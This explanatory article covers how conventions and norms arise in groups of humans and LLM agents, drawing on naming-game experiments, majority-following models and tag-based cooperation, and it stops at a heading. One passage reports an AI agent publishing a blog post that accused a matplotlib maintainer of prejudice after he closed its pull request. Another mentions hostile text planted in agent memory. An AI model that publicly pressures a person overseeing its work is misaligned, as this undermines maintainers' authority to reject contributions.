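# How groups of humans and AI agents that share values and norms form and last

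## What is a group that shares norms, and when do groups make a society?

A group is a set of agents that recognise one another as members and share some norms. A norm is a rule of conduct that each member follows because of what they expect from the others. An agent is anything that chooses actions to pursue goals, such as a person or an AI system that writes code on request. Philosophers, economists and biologists have long studied how human and animal groups form and why some outlast their founders. AI agents now work with people and with each other, and researchers have begun to ask how far the same explanations hold for groups that include them.

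People and AI agents both work on dotnet/runtime, a software project that holds the core code of .NET, a free platform for building applications. Contributors propose a change by opening a "pull request", which the project's maintainers review and then merge or close. Microsoft, whose engineers lead the work, counted 6,181 pull requests between May 2025 and March 2026. Its own staff opened at least 3,082 of them, and other human contributors opened about 1,411. An AI agent, GitHub's Copilot Coding Agent, wrote 878, of which the maintainers had merged 535. The other 810 came from simpler bots, such as those that update software components.

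The project has a code of conduct, the Contributor Covenant, which many open-source projects use. But Microsoft staff answer to their employer, while outside contributors may answer to employers or users of their own. The agent cannot open a pull request by itself. A human maintainer asked for each of its 878 pull requests, and the .NET team keeps responsibility for whatever it ships. So the agent's work has to meet the group's rules, but it is doubtful whether the agent is a member, and the answer depends on what members of a group share.

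### Values, conventions, norms and commitments

A value is a standard by which an agent judges outcomes or conduct as better or worse. For example, a programmer might value correctness in code more than speed. Two programmers can share this value without having met, and they cannot use it to decide whether to indent their code with tabs or spaces.

A convention is one of several workable ways of coordinating, such as driving on the right, which each person follows because the others do. The standard account is from the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). On his definition, everyone conforms to some regularity in behavior and expects everyone else to conform. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions, and each person wants any one more to conform if nearly all the others do. Each would also have wanted any one more to conform to some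 alternative regularity if nearly everyone had followed that one instead. All of this is common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

A convention must have an alternative, which makes it arbitrary. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) gives the example of greetings. Some groups shake hands, some bow and some kiss on the cheek, and any of these works as long as the group settles on one. Eating and sleeping aren't conventions, even though everyone does them, because they have no alternative. A convention also doesn't need an explicit agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) cites David Hume's example of two men in a rowing boat who fall into the same stroke without any agreement. It also cites Bertrand Russell's remark that people who could not yet speak can hardly have held a parliament to decide what to call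 a cow.

People who follow a norm care about what others think they ought to do, as well as what others do. In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014) imagines a motorcycle club whose members all wear a red bandanna. Each wears it because the others do and because they would take offence if he didn't. The norm would no longer exist if everyone else on earth vanished, even though the last member would still have his bandanna.

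The example contains both of the expectations in Bicchieri's theory, which a review of her book *Norms in the Wild* calls empirical and normative. Empirical expectations are beliefs about how people in the group behave and will behave. Normative expectations are beliefs about how those people think one ought to behave. A social norm exists where people prefer to follow a rule on condition that they hold both expectations. This condition affects which excuses people accept. Bicchieri observes that a club member who has not paid his dues can reasonably plead that nobody pays, but a soldier who has killed prisoners cannot plead that his comrades did the same. She calls norms like the soldier's moral, since people's allegiance to them does not depend on what others do.

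Bicchieri's account also separates norms from values. She says many studies in social psychology find no correlation between people's personal beliefs about what is right and their behaviour, even in the case of honesty. Behaviour correlates more reliably with what people believe their group approves of. So a human group can have a working norm even if its members' values differ, and may lack one even if they hold the same values. This research is on humans, and language models may differ.

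People back norms with sanctions, which are penalties for breaking them or rewards for keeping them. Sanctions may be as informal as gossip, or they may belong to an institution, which is a set of rules with recognised ways of making, interpreting and enforcing them. Matplotlib, an open-source project that makes charting software, has such an institution. Its *Community management guide* tells moderators to warn a user first, then ban them temporarily (for one week by default), and only then ban them permanently. Users can appeal. Moderators may skip these stages in some circumstances, including when the user "is an agent or bot".

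The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounts that in February 2026 an AI agent sent the project a small speed improvement for an issue labelled "Good first issue". The maintainer Scott Shambaugh closed the request because the project keeps such issues for people who are new to open-source programming. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The project's norm rested on expectations among people, and Shambaugh wrote in reply that the community had been entirely human until a few weeks before.

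To make a commitment is to bind one's future conduct in a way that others can rely on. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert has argued that the bond in many groups is a joint commitment, which the parties make together and none can cancel alone. Her best-known example is two people who have agreed to go for a walk together. If one of them leaves without a word, the other has grounds to complain, even if the walk was no use to either. A convention leaves more freedom. A driver who moves from France to Britain starts driving on the left without asking anyone in France to release her.

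### Three games

Game theorists describe such situations with payoffs, numbers that measure how good each outcome is for each player. In a coordination game, two programmers might choose between tabs and spaces, and each gets 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Both ways of matching are equilibria, meaning that neither programmer gains by switching alone. Now suppose both prefer tabs, so matching on tabs gives each of them 2, while matching on spaces still gives 1. If they already use spaces, the first to switch drops from 1 to 0. If a programmer thinks the other will choose tabs with probability p, choosing tabs is worth 2p and choosing spaces is worth 1 − p, so tabs are the better choice only if p is above one third. A worse convention can therefore survive among people who would all prefer the better one.

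In the donation game, the players' interests conflict. Each can give up an amount c to give the other a larger benefit b. Suppose checking a colleague's code takes an hour and saves the colleague three, so c is 1 and b is 3. If both donate, each gains 2 hours, and if both refuse, each gains 0. But a player who refuses saves an hour whatever the other does, so two players who consider only their own gain both refuse.

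A norm can change this. Suppose that anyone who refuses a partner who has donated meets with disapproval, and that the disapproval is as bad as losing 2. The payoffs to one player are then:

| | The other donates | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Donate | 2 | −1 |
| Refuse, without the norm | 3 | 0 |
| Refuse, with the norm | 1 | 0 |

With the norm in place, donating is the best reply to a donor, but refusing is still the best reply to a refuser. The dilemma has become a coordination game with two equilibria, a good one where both donate and a bad one where both refuse. Donating is the better choice if the other player is more than 50% likely to donate, which makes it an example of Bicchieri's conditional preference. If the penalty from disapproval were less than 1, refusing would still be the best reply to both donors and refusers.

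The public goods game extends the problem to larger groups. Four members each receive 10 and can put any part of it into a pot, which the organiser doubles and divides equally among all four. If everyone puts in 10, everyone gets back 20. If one member holds back, the pot of 30 becomes 60 and each gets 15, so the one who held back has 25. If nobody contributes, all stay at 10. Each unit in the pot returns only half a unit to its giver, and in a group of twenty, with the same doubling, it would return a tenth. In the donation game a player can refuse the partner who refused him, but a member who stops contributing to the pot to punish someone who held back also hurts those who contributed.

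### LLM agents and their identity

An LLM agent is an AI agent whose choices come from a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Other software turns the model into an agent by calling it repeatedly. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) describes this software as also adding memory logs and tool outputs to the text as needed.

In the simulation *MicroVerse* (2026), an agent has working, long-term and identity memory. Its working memory holds the current observation and the result of the last action. Its long-term memory holds events, relationships and reflections that the agent has written down, each scored from 1 to 10 for importance. Its identity memory holds two profiles, each listing values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. One profile stays fixed. The other starts as a copy of it, and the agent can revise that copy,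 including its values, only when enough important memories have built up.

A person who joins a group remains one person, and the same person, over time. Copying, memory resets and model updates can each make this untrue of an LLM agent.

An operator can copy an agent in several ways. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, distinguishes copying only the weights (the model's numbers, fixed by training), copying the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions) as well, and copying the entire conversation so far. It also asks whether seventeen running instances of Claude, Anthropic's model, are one agent or seventeen. It proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, which is hard to do when instances come and go within a single task.

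A memory reset keeps the model's skills but removes the record of what the agent promised and to whom. Someone can also tamper with that record. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) warns that hostile text in an agent's memory can redirect its behaviour long after it gets there. A model update keeps the memories but changes the model that reads them.

There are at least two ways to decide whether an agent is still the same one. *Agent Identity Evals* uses similarity, treating an agent as the same as long as no chosen attribute changes by more than the tolerance set for it. The answer then depends on the attributes chosen and the length of time. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) objects that two copies can have identical memories and give identical answers about who they are. It instead requires a traceable line of descent and the authority to carry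 on as the successor.

If an agent has made a commitment to a group, only descent and authority can settle which copy is now bound by it. But if the group admitted the agent because of its values, members also need to know whether it still has them. Similarity is the better test of that, because an authorised successor's values may have drifted a long way.

### Two accounts of a society

A society, in a broad sense, is a lasting population of agents with recognised membership or common rules, and it usually contains many overlapping groups. Authors disagree about which of these features is essential.

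In *What Is a Society?*, the biologist Mark Moffett defines a society mainly by membership. He describes it as a group larger than an immediate family that can last for generations and controls access to the space it occupies. Its members see one another as belonging together and apart from other such groups. Moffett deliberately leaves cooperation out of the definition. Edward O. Wilson had defined societies by cooperation, and so had to include schools of fish and clouds of gnats, in which no animal has a lasting tie to the whole. Cooperation also shifts quickly and crosses borders, while members of one society may be at odds. Moffett also rejects political independence as a test, because the wandering bands within a hunter-gatherer society each ran their own affairs.

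Moffett distinguishes between recognising fellow members individually and recognising them by shared markers. Chimpanzees must know every other member individually, and their communities reach only a little over two hundred. A chimpanzee that moves to a new community and keeps catching termites in its old way meets no hostility for it, which suggests that chimpanzees do not treat such habits as signs of membership. Humans use accent, dress, ritual and gesture as markers, and a stranger who has the right ones passes as a fellow member. Recognition by markers removes the limit that memory puts on a group's size, and colonies of Argentine ants, which use scent as their marker, run into the billions.

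The requirement of space is the most debatable part of the definition. It excludes street gangs and dispersed peoples such as the Romani, who live among the members of other societies. It is also hard to apply to geladas, monkeys whose small, lasting units mingle but are indifferent to one another. Moffett considers dropping the requirement but keeps it, based more on usage than on fact, because people don't normally speak of ethnic groups as societies within societies.

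The computer scientists Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, start from how agents act. They require four properties of an AI agent society, and for each they describe a system that fails for want of it:

- Individualised objectives. Each agent pursues its own interests or its user's, even against the others or the system as a whole. A planner, an executor and a reviewer that exist only to produce code together do not qualify, though their roles differ.
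- Rules and governance. Agents that meet here and there on the open internet, with no common rules and no way to settle disputes, are not a society.
- Autonomy. Trading programs that carry out fixed strategies form, at most, a society of the firms that run them.
- Scale and complexity. Two or three agents haggling over a price are too few. Chatbots that serve billions of people fail as well, because they have no lasting influence on one another.

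Lee and colleagues hold that no AI population yet has all four properties, but their evidence for this is limited. They grant that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is large enough, but mark it down because public posts do not reveal how far human users steer the agents or what objectives they have set. Moltbook may still have the properties that these posts cannot confirm. Lee and colleagues also do not say how large a population must be, and they leave measuring all four properties to future work.

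The two accounts disagree about whether some markets are societies. Imagine ten thousand AI agents that trade on one platform for years. Each trades for its own user and chooses its own tactics, under rules that the operator enforces with fines. On Lee and colleagues' account, these agents could be a society. They say explicitly that profit-seekers in a financial market may form one, even if all have the same aim. Moffett would not call the agents a society, because the market holds no physical territory. Even if he dropped that requirement, agents that trade with one another need not see one another as belonging together. If they began to treat account holders as their own kind and others as outsiders, they would meet his central condition without any change to the rules.

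The two accounts differ because they have different purposes. Moffett wants to explain what keeps a bounded population together and what splits it, and he traces most splits to members who no longer agree on who belongs. Lee and colleagues want to know when the behaviour of many agents, such as collusion or herding, has to be explained at the level of the whole population.

Researchers can also study that behaviour without using the word "society". Bülbül (2026), in *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents*, proposes the term "artificial social fact" for a pattern that arises from repeated interaction among AI agents, can't be explained by any single agent's behaviour, and can then shape what other agents do. A convention among LLM agents could be such a fact even if the agents don't regard one another as members of a group.

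## How does a shared convention arise, and what overturns it?

A group can settle on a convention without a leader, a vote, or any member seeing what the whole group does. Researchers study this using the naming game, a model that dates to work by Luc Steels in 1995. They have since run it with human volunteers and, more recently, LLM agents.

### The naming game

In the basic version, a population of agents has to agree on a name for an object. Each agent keeps a list of names, which starts empty, and the same steps repeat:

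1. Two agents meet at random, one as the speaker and the other as the hearer.
2. The speaker says a name from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
3. If the hearer's list contains that name, both agents delete all their other names.
4. If it doesn't, the hearer adds the name.

At first the agents invent many names and their lists grow. But each success removes rival names from two lists, and the most widely known names succeed most often. A small lead therefore grows until only one name is left. Which name survives depends on chance, and no agent needs to aim for agreement across the whole population.

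Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a version of this game with 24 LLM agents. In each game, two randomly paired agents each picked one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five games, with both players' choices and points, and included an instruction to maximise its own score. The prompt described a long game against a single "Player 2" and did not mention a population. Agents therefore had an incentive to match their partners but none to bring about agreement across the group.

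The researchers ran each population on a single model: Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With every model, the agents in a population came to use a single letter. This took about 15 population rounds (an agent plays a game or two in each), but longer with Llama 2, the least advanced model. Populations of 200 Llama 3 agents agreed in about as many rounds as populations of 24. Agents also agreed when they could choose from the whole alphabet.

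The agents' behaviour after each game explains why they converged. In a version with only two letters, a Llama 3.1 agent that had matched its first partner picked the same letter again 99.4% of the time. After a mismatch, it switched to its partner's letter 97.3% of the time. These habits have much the same effect as deleting and adding names in the basic game.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have read about the naming game in training and may just be reproducing its known result. Ashery and colleagues had partly guarded against this by rewriting the prompt in two other styles and replacing the letters with random strings of characters. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), they also point out that the groups favoured certain names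 even when individual agents had no preference. A model could not have learned from text about the game which of two random strings to favour. The models may still have learned in training to copy a partner after a mismatch, and the experiment cannot show whether they work this out from the payoffs instead.

### A preference that no single agent shows

When the choice was between Q and M, all 40 populations of Llama 3.1 agents settled on M. If only chance decided the winner, each name would have won about equally often. Before its first game, the same model had no clear bias toward either name, picking M in 5,079 of 10,000 trials.

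Ashery and colleagues traced the preference to how agents respond to their memories. Some agents had failed to match twice, first picking M while their partner picked Q, then picking Q while their next partner picked M. Others had the same history with the letters swapped. An unbiased model would return to its first letter equally often in both cases, but agents with the first history went back to M 85% of the time, while agents with the second went back to Q only 45% of the time. By their third game, agents were picking M about 56% of the time overall. More of them then met partners who picked M, which gave them more successes with M to remember.

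Llama 3 populations also chose M in all 40 runs, Llama 2 populations in 36, and Claude populations in 26. A version of Llama 3.1 that hadn't been trained to follow instructions also developed a bias by its second game, so instruction training can't be the only cause of the bias.

Groups can reverse their members' preferences. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, tested four models on eleven pairs of words, many with social meaning. To study large groups with less computation, they measured how likely each model was to choose each word given every possible memory of up to five games, then simulated agents using those probabilities. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

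Larger groups make more predictable choices. Given "White" and "African", groups of three GPT-4o agents settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72%, groups of a hundred 98%, and groups of a thousand practically always. A few lucky matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but in a large group this luck averages out and a slight bias in how agents respond to their memories decides it. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) likewise found that larger populations suppress chance drift. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. However, large groups of Llama agents did not always settle on one word when the choice was between "old" and "young" or between "less" and "more".

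All these populations consisted of copies of one model. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) combined twelve agents running a larger model with twelve running a smaller one from the same family, and gave them three labels to choose from. The smaller model's agents moved most of the way to the label the larger model's agents preferred. In a mix of three similarly sized models from different families, the models' preferred labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, fairly close to an even split. A mixed population may therefore end up with the habits of its most capable members.

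### How a minority overturns a convention

Once a group has a convention, a member who tries another name alone only fails to match the others. But human conventions change, often quickly. *The emergence of consensus*, a review by Andrea Baronchelli, cites unmarried couples living together and attitudes to same-sex relationships as examples. One explanation is a committed minority, whose members keep to an alternative whatever the others do.

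A simplified example shows why the size of this minority matters. Suppose each ordinary member uses the name its partners used most often in its last five games. If 10% of the group is committed to a new name, an ordinary member has less than a 1% chance of having seen it in at least three of those games. A few members switch for a while, but the new name's share stalls at about 11%. If 25% are committed, the chance is about 10%. The members who switch raise the new name's share to about 33%, which doubles the chance that others will switch, and this continues until the whole group has changed. The tipping point in this example is about 17%. It would be 11% with a memory of three games and would approach 50% with a very long memory.

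In 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues had groups of people play a coordination game and found that a committed minority could overturn a group's convention once it made up about 25% of the group. Ashery and colleagues note that this tipping point ranges from 10% to 40% in theoretical models. Estimates from outside the laboratory vary even more, from 0.3% for some changes in language and society to 30–40% for gender conventions in company leadership.

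Ashery and colleagues then tested whether a convention could be overturned among LLM agents. They filled every agent's memory with one letter and introduced agents that always played the other. They counted the convention as overturned once the players' letters matched in 95% of recent games. Each model's populations tended to favour the letter M.

| Model | Population | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
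|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Only Claude's result is close to the human figure. Llama 3.1 agents dropped Q without any committed agents, while Llama 2 agents dropped M only when committed agents made up two thirds of the population. The counts are rough because they come from ten runs per test, or three for Llama 3, whose agents also had a shorter memory. But the differences are too large to suggest a universal threshold of 25%. The share of committed agents needed depends on the model and on how strongly agents are drawn to the existing convention.

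The threshold may still be predictable for a particular group. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), Andreoni and colleagues showed in experiments in 2021 that measurable features of a population predict its tipping point. In a simulation of 1,000 agents, *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking* found that an innovation always spread quickly when more than 25% of agents were committed to it, and did not spread at all in the time allowed when fewer than 19% were. Between 19% and 25%, the speed depended heavily on the mix of agent types.

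The old convention may have committed defenders too. *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks* modelled two committed groups with opposing opinions. As long as the defenders stay below a critical share of the population, enough challengers can still make the network switch suddenly to their opinion. If the defenders exceed that share, additional challengers win members over gradually, with no tipping point.

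### Following the majority

An agent in the naming game knows only its own recent games. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia let each agent see what all the others currently chose. A program picked one agent at a time, gave it a list of the other agents and their opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The opinions were meaningless letters, and the researchers regularly swapped the letters' roles to cancel out a model's bias toward one letter. The agents had no memory and received no points, and the prompt did not ask them to agree, though it called the other agents "friends".

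Nearly all of the ten models followed the same rule. Let m be the number of agents with the first opinion minus the number with the second, divided by the total. It is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 when all agree. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion is then

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If β is 0 they choose at random, and if it is very large they almost always join the larger side. Physicists use the same formula for the tiny magnets inside a piece of iron, which tend to line up with one another.

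In a group split 60/40, m is 0.2. With β = 2, an agent joins the majority with probability ½[tanh(0.4) + 1], or about 0.69. That is more than the majority's current share of 0.60, so the majority tends to grow. With β = 0.8, the probability would be only 0.58, and the majority would tend to shrink. The threshold is β = 1, below which a group hovers around an even split.

A force β above 1 gives a group a lasting majority, but unanimity takes a stronger force. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent picks the other opinion with a probability of about e^(−2β), which is 1.8% for β = 2. In a group of 20, about one agent slips this way every three rounds of updates, so the group is often unanimous. In a group of 500, about nine agents slip every round, so the group is almost never unanimous. The expected number of slips per round falls below one when β is greater than (ln N)/2 for a group of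 N agents. De Marzo and colleagues reach the same threshold by calculating how far the group's average opinion fluctuates. For β = 2, the threshold is a group size of about 55. Below that size a group agrees quickly, and well above it the expected wait for unanimity grows exponentially with the number of agents.

For most of the models, the majority force also weakened as the group grew. The critical group size is the point at which this falling force meets the rising threshold. It was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, about 80 for GPT-4o and about 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group the researchers tested. Groups of 50 agents running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku did not agree in any of 20 simulations.

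De Marzo and colleagues also ran a simulation in which groups could split. They began with 150 Llama 3 70B agents and updated each about ten times. If the agents still disagreed, the program separated them by opinion into two groups, then repeated the process with each group. A group counted as stable once it had held together twice in a row. Over ten rounds, the original group split into smaller stable ones, and one subgroup of 25 agents agreed quickly, as expected if the critical size is about 30. Because the program divided the agents, the simulation shows how large a group of them can be and still agree, but not how they would split if they could choose.

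The "human scale" in the paper's title refers to Dunbar's number, the estimated number of relationships a person can maintain, which De Marzo and colleagues put at about 200. But the agents only read a list of letters and maintained no relationships. De Marzo told Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, that the results show a basic ingredient of coordination, not an ability to work together on complex tasks.

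Agents can follow a majority even when they gain nothing by it. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) suggests that models pick up this tendency from human text. People conform partly because others may judge them, and a model trained on their writing can reproduce this behaviour even when nobody is there to judge it. The paper cites an experiment in which models voted in simulated meetings on questions without a correct answer. Five of six models gave in to their peers more often when they had social reasons to, such as a named rather than secret ballot.

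### Why large groups stop agreeing

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for the size limit: models have trouble identifying a weak majority in a long list. In tests of six models with the same prompt, agents always joined a 75% to 25% majority, however long the list was, but had more trouble following narrower majorities as the list grew. When Itkin added the exact tally to GPT-4o's prompt, its tendency to follow the majority no longer weakened with group size.

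This suggests that the list causes the trouble, though not necessarily because GPT-4o can't count it. When Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, its performance did not decline as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues also found no major difference in simple counting tasks as lists got longer. GPT-4o seems able to find the majority when that is the task, but does so less reliably when asked which opinion to support. If so, a designer could raise the limit just by giving agents the totals.

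Itkin further concludes that some models have no size limit. This depends partly on what counts as agreement. Itkin uses the threshold β = 1, which requires only a lasting majority, whereas De Marzo and colleagues require unanimity. DeepSeek-chat's majority force stayed at about 1.9 in groups of every size, which is always above Itkin's threshold. But by the (log N)/2 threshold, groups of more than about 45 DeepSeek agents would rarely be unanimous. Because the thresholds differ, Itkin's limit of about 900 agents for GPT-4o does not contradict the earlier figure of 80.

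### Newer models

The models tested by Ashery and colleagues and by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia date from 2023 and 2024. Some newer models show less sign of a size limit. In Itkin's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, two models that reason before they answer, always identified the majority, even a narrow one, in lists of every length.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and two versions of Qwen3, and confirmed that more advanced models follow the majority more closely. This time most of the opinions had meaning, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. The same rule fitted the agents' choices once the researchers added a bias h toward the opinion a model prefers, which gives P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1].

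The two forces can pull in opposite directions. If the bias is weak enough, a group can get stuck on the opinion its members disfavour. With β = 2, this can happen when h is below about 0.27. At that threshold, an agent in an evenly divided group would choose its preferred opinion about 74% of the time. The bias was weak enough in more than 60% of the hundred opinion pairs for Google's Gemma 3 27B, and in about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

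One such pair was classifying people by gender self-identification or by biological sex. Groups of 50 Gemma agents that began evenly divided always came to support self-identification, but when 90% started out favoring biological sex, nearly every group kept that view. The researchers then added 35 stubborn agents that never gave up the opposing view to a group that supported self-identification. The group changed sides and did not change back after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, where the model's bias was stronger, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

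In the naming-game tests, the committed agents stayed in the population. Gemma's result shows that they may not need to, because the members they converted reinforce the new opinion in one another. Agents in these groups had no memory between updates, so the minority's influence could persist only through the others' current opinions. For some pairs, adding stubborn agents equal to less than 10% of the regular ones was enough to tip a group.

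### Why a shared label is less than a costly norm

Anagnou and Salge propose a test for norms that doesn't require agents to think like people. A group has a norm if its members behave alike, if they keep the pattern going by rewarding or punishing one another, and if a similar group could have settled on a different pattern. The small naming-game populations pass, because an agent's score depends on whether its partner matches it, and different runs end with different letters. The largest populations in Flint and colleagues' study fail, because every run ends with the same word. The agents in De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia's experiment also fail, because they had no way to reward or punish one another.

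But even a population that passes this test may not have a social norm in Bicchieri's sense. Agents in the naming game express no disapproval, and the scoring alone gives players a reason to keep the convention, since a player who drops the group's name loses 50 points where it could have gained 100. An agent that cares only about its own score will keep to the shared name, but it will refuse to give in the donation game. Agreement on a name is therefore little evidence that the same agents would keep a norm when doing so lowered their own scores.

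Many human conventions govern people whose interests conflict. Anagnou and Salge cite a survey of more than 300 Indian villages where landowners and labourers split the harvest. Almost everyone within a village used the same split, but it differed even between villages with similar soil and rainfall. The split is as arbitrary as a name, but changing it would benefit one side at the other's expense.

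A norm is also harder to overturn when the first people to abandon it end up worse off. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* observes that this often happens, even when people share reasons to change. The committed agents in the naming game lose points in almost every early round, but they carry on because the experimenters programmed them to. People who want to change a real norm have to choose to accept such losses, so a minority large enough to tip the group may never form.

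## How do agents find others who share their norms?

In the naming game, agents meet at random. People usually have some choice about whom they deal with, and they tend to choose people like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. Homophily can divide a population into groups before anyone keeps a list of members or excludes outsiders.

### How copying neighbours leaves lasting differences

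The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1997), in *The Dissemination of Culture*, asked why people who become more alike when they interact do not all end up the same. His model is a map of sites, which might be villages. Each site has a culture made up of features, such as language, religion and style of dress, and each feature can take one of several traits. With five features and ten traits numbered from 0 to 9, five digits describe a site's culture. The same steps then repeat:

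1. The program picks a site at random, and then one of its neighbours.
2. The two interact with a probability equal to the share of features on which they already agree.
3. If they interact, the site copies the neighbour's trait on one feature where they differ.

Suppose a site with the culture 82330 has a neighbour with 67730. They agree on two features out of five, so they have a 40% chance of interacting. If they do, the site might copy the neighbour's first trait and become 62330. They now agree on three features, and their chance of interacting again rises to 60%.

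Each interaction makes two neighbours more alike, but it can also cut one of them off from another neighbour. For example, three villages in a row might have three features each, with West at 111, Middle at 123 and East at 224. Middle shares one trait with each of the others. If Middle copies West's second trait, it becomes 113 and has nothing left in common with East, so the two will never interact again. West and Middle will become identical, and East will stay as it is. But if West copies Middle's second trait first, all three villages will have a 2 in second place. None of them can then lose it, so neighbours will always have something in common, and the whole row will become uniform.

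Change stops only when every pair of neighbouring sites is either identical or completely different. *Axelrod's model of dissemination of culture* proves that every run ends in such a state and that the starting cultures affect which one. The lasting differences come from the rule that sites with nothing in common do not interact, not from any wish to be different or to avoid strangers. Without that rule the map always becomes uniform, as the Spanish physics institute IFISC notes in its lecture slides.

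The number of regions depends on how likely neighbours are to start with nothing in common. With five features and ten traits, this probability is 0.9⁵, or 59%. With fifteen features it falls to 21%, and with five features and fifteen traits it rises to 71%. Axelrod accordingly found fewer regions when he added features and more when he added traits. To his surprise, very large maps ended up with fewer regions than medium-sized ones. A large map takes longer to settle, which gives big regions more time to absorb small ones.

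These boundaries are fragile if traits also occasionally change at random. Axelrod (1995), in *Potential Extensions of Axelrod's Culture Model*, pointed out that a random change can give two incompatible neighbours something in common. They then start to interact, and the boundary between them may dissolve. *Global culture* found that these random changes can bring a finite population to a single culture, although the time needed grows without limit as the population grows.

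According to *Local Convergence and Global Diversity* (2011), boundaries between groups are much more stable when each village responds to several neighbours at once. If a village changes at random, the combined influence of its own region tends to reverse the change before it can spread. On this account, groups stay different from one another partly because each discourages its own members from experimenting.

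### Tags, and the trouble with faking them

Agents in Axelrod's model lose nothing by copying each other, but many norms require people to give something up to help others. Someone who helps only those who would help in return has to recognise them, and may have only an accent or a style of dress to judge by. In *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001) tested whether such arbitrary signs, or tags, could support giving in the donation game.

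Each of the 100 agents in their simulation had a tag, which was a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance. An agent donated if its partner's tag differed from its own by no more than its tolerance. For example, an agent with a tag of 0.50 and a tolerance of 0.02 would help a partner at 0.51 but not one at 0.55. A donation lowered the giver's score by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. In each generation, every agent had three chances to donate to partners drawn at random. Agents with higher scores had more offspring, which inherited their parent's tag and tolerance except for occasional mutations.

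Over 30,000 generations, the agents took 73.6% of their chances to donate, although they had no memory and rarely met the same partner twice. Most of the time, 75–80% of them belonged to one cluster with nearly identical tags. If all the members of a cluster help one another, each receives and makes an average of three donations per generation, for a score of 2.7. A mutant with a similar tag, but too little tolerance to help any of them, receives three and makes none, so it scores 3. When such a mutant appeared, its descendants multiplied and the donation rate fell. But they had all inherited its tag, so they helped one another, and the rate recovered once they had replaced the old cluster.

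This cycle needed frequent chances to donate and a low cost of donating. The donation rate was only 4.3% when agents had two chances to donate per generation instead of three, and 24.7% when they had three chances but the cost was 0.5.

The recovery also depended on a restriction that Roberts and Sherratt (2002), in *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, criticised. Tolerance could not fall below zero, and identical tags differ by zero, so agents with identical tags had to help one another. This ruled out the most obvious cheat, an agent that carries the group's tag and helps nobody. *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation* (2011) recounts that cooperation declined when Roberts and Sherratt allowed agents to refuse partners with identical tags. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2002), in a reply with the same title, conceded that their agents always donated to partners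 with the same tag.

Mutations also can't push an agent's tolerance below zero, so they tend to raise the tolerance of a cluster that is already near zero. *A Minimal Model for Tag-based Cooperation* reproduced the rise and fall of clusters by adding a similar small bias toward mutations from intolerant to tolerant.

Later models allow cheats and still find some cooperation. Suppose that cooperators help only partners with their own tag, that defectors help nobody, and that agents mutate equally often to every combination of tag and behaviour. In a finite population with K tags, cooperators are then more common than defectors on average if

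b/c > (K + 1)/(K − 1).

With two tags, cooperation needs a benefit more than three times its cost, while with ten tags, 1.23 times is enough. Defectors can take over among the holders of one tag, but they get nothing from cooperators with a different tag. More tags therefore give cooperation more chances to start again.

Location also helps agents find others who share their norms. *Perception without Self-Matching* reports that tags commonly increase cooperation in models where agents interact with their neighbours. If offspring stay near their parents, a neighbour with the same tag is often a relative that behaves the same way. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a spatial model by Jansen and van Baalen in which tag and behaviour are only loosely linked, so a cheat can acquire the right tag. So tags can sustain cooperation across a population, even though cheats may ruin any one group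 that relies on tags.

### Markers for people who want to coordinate

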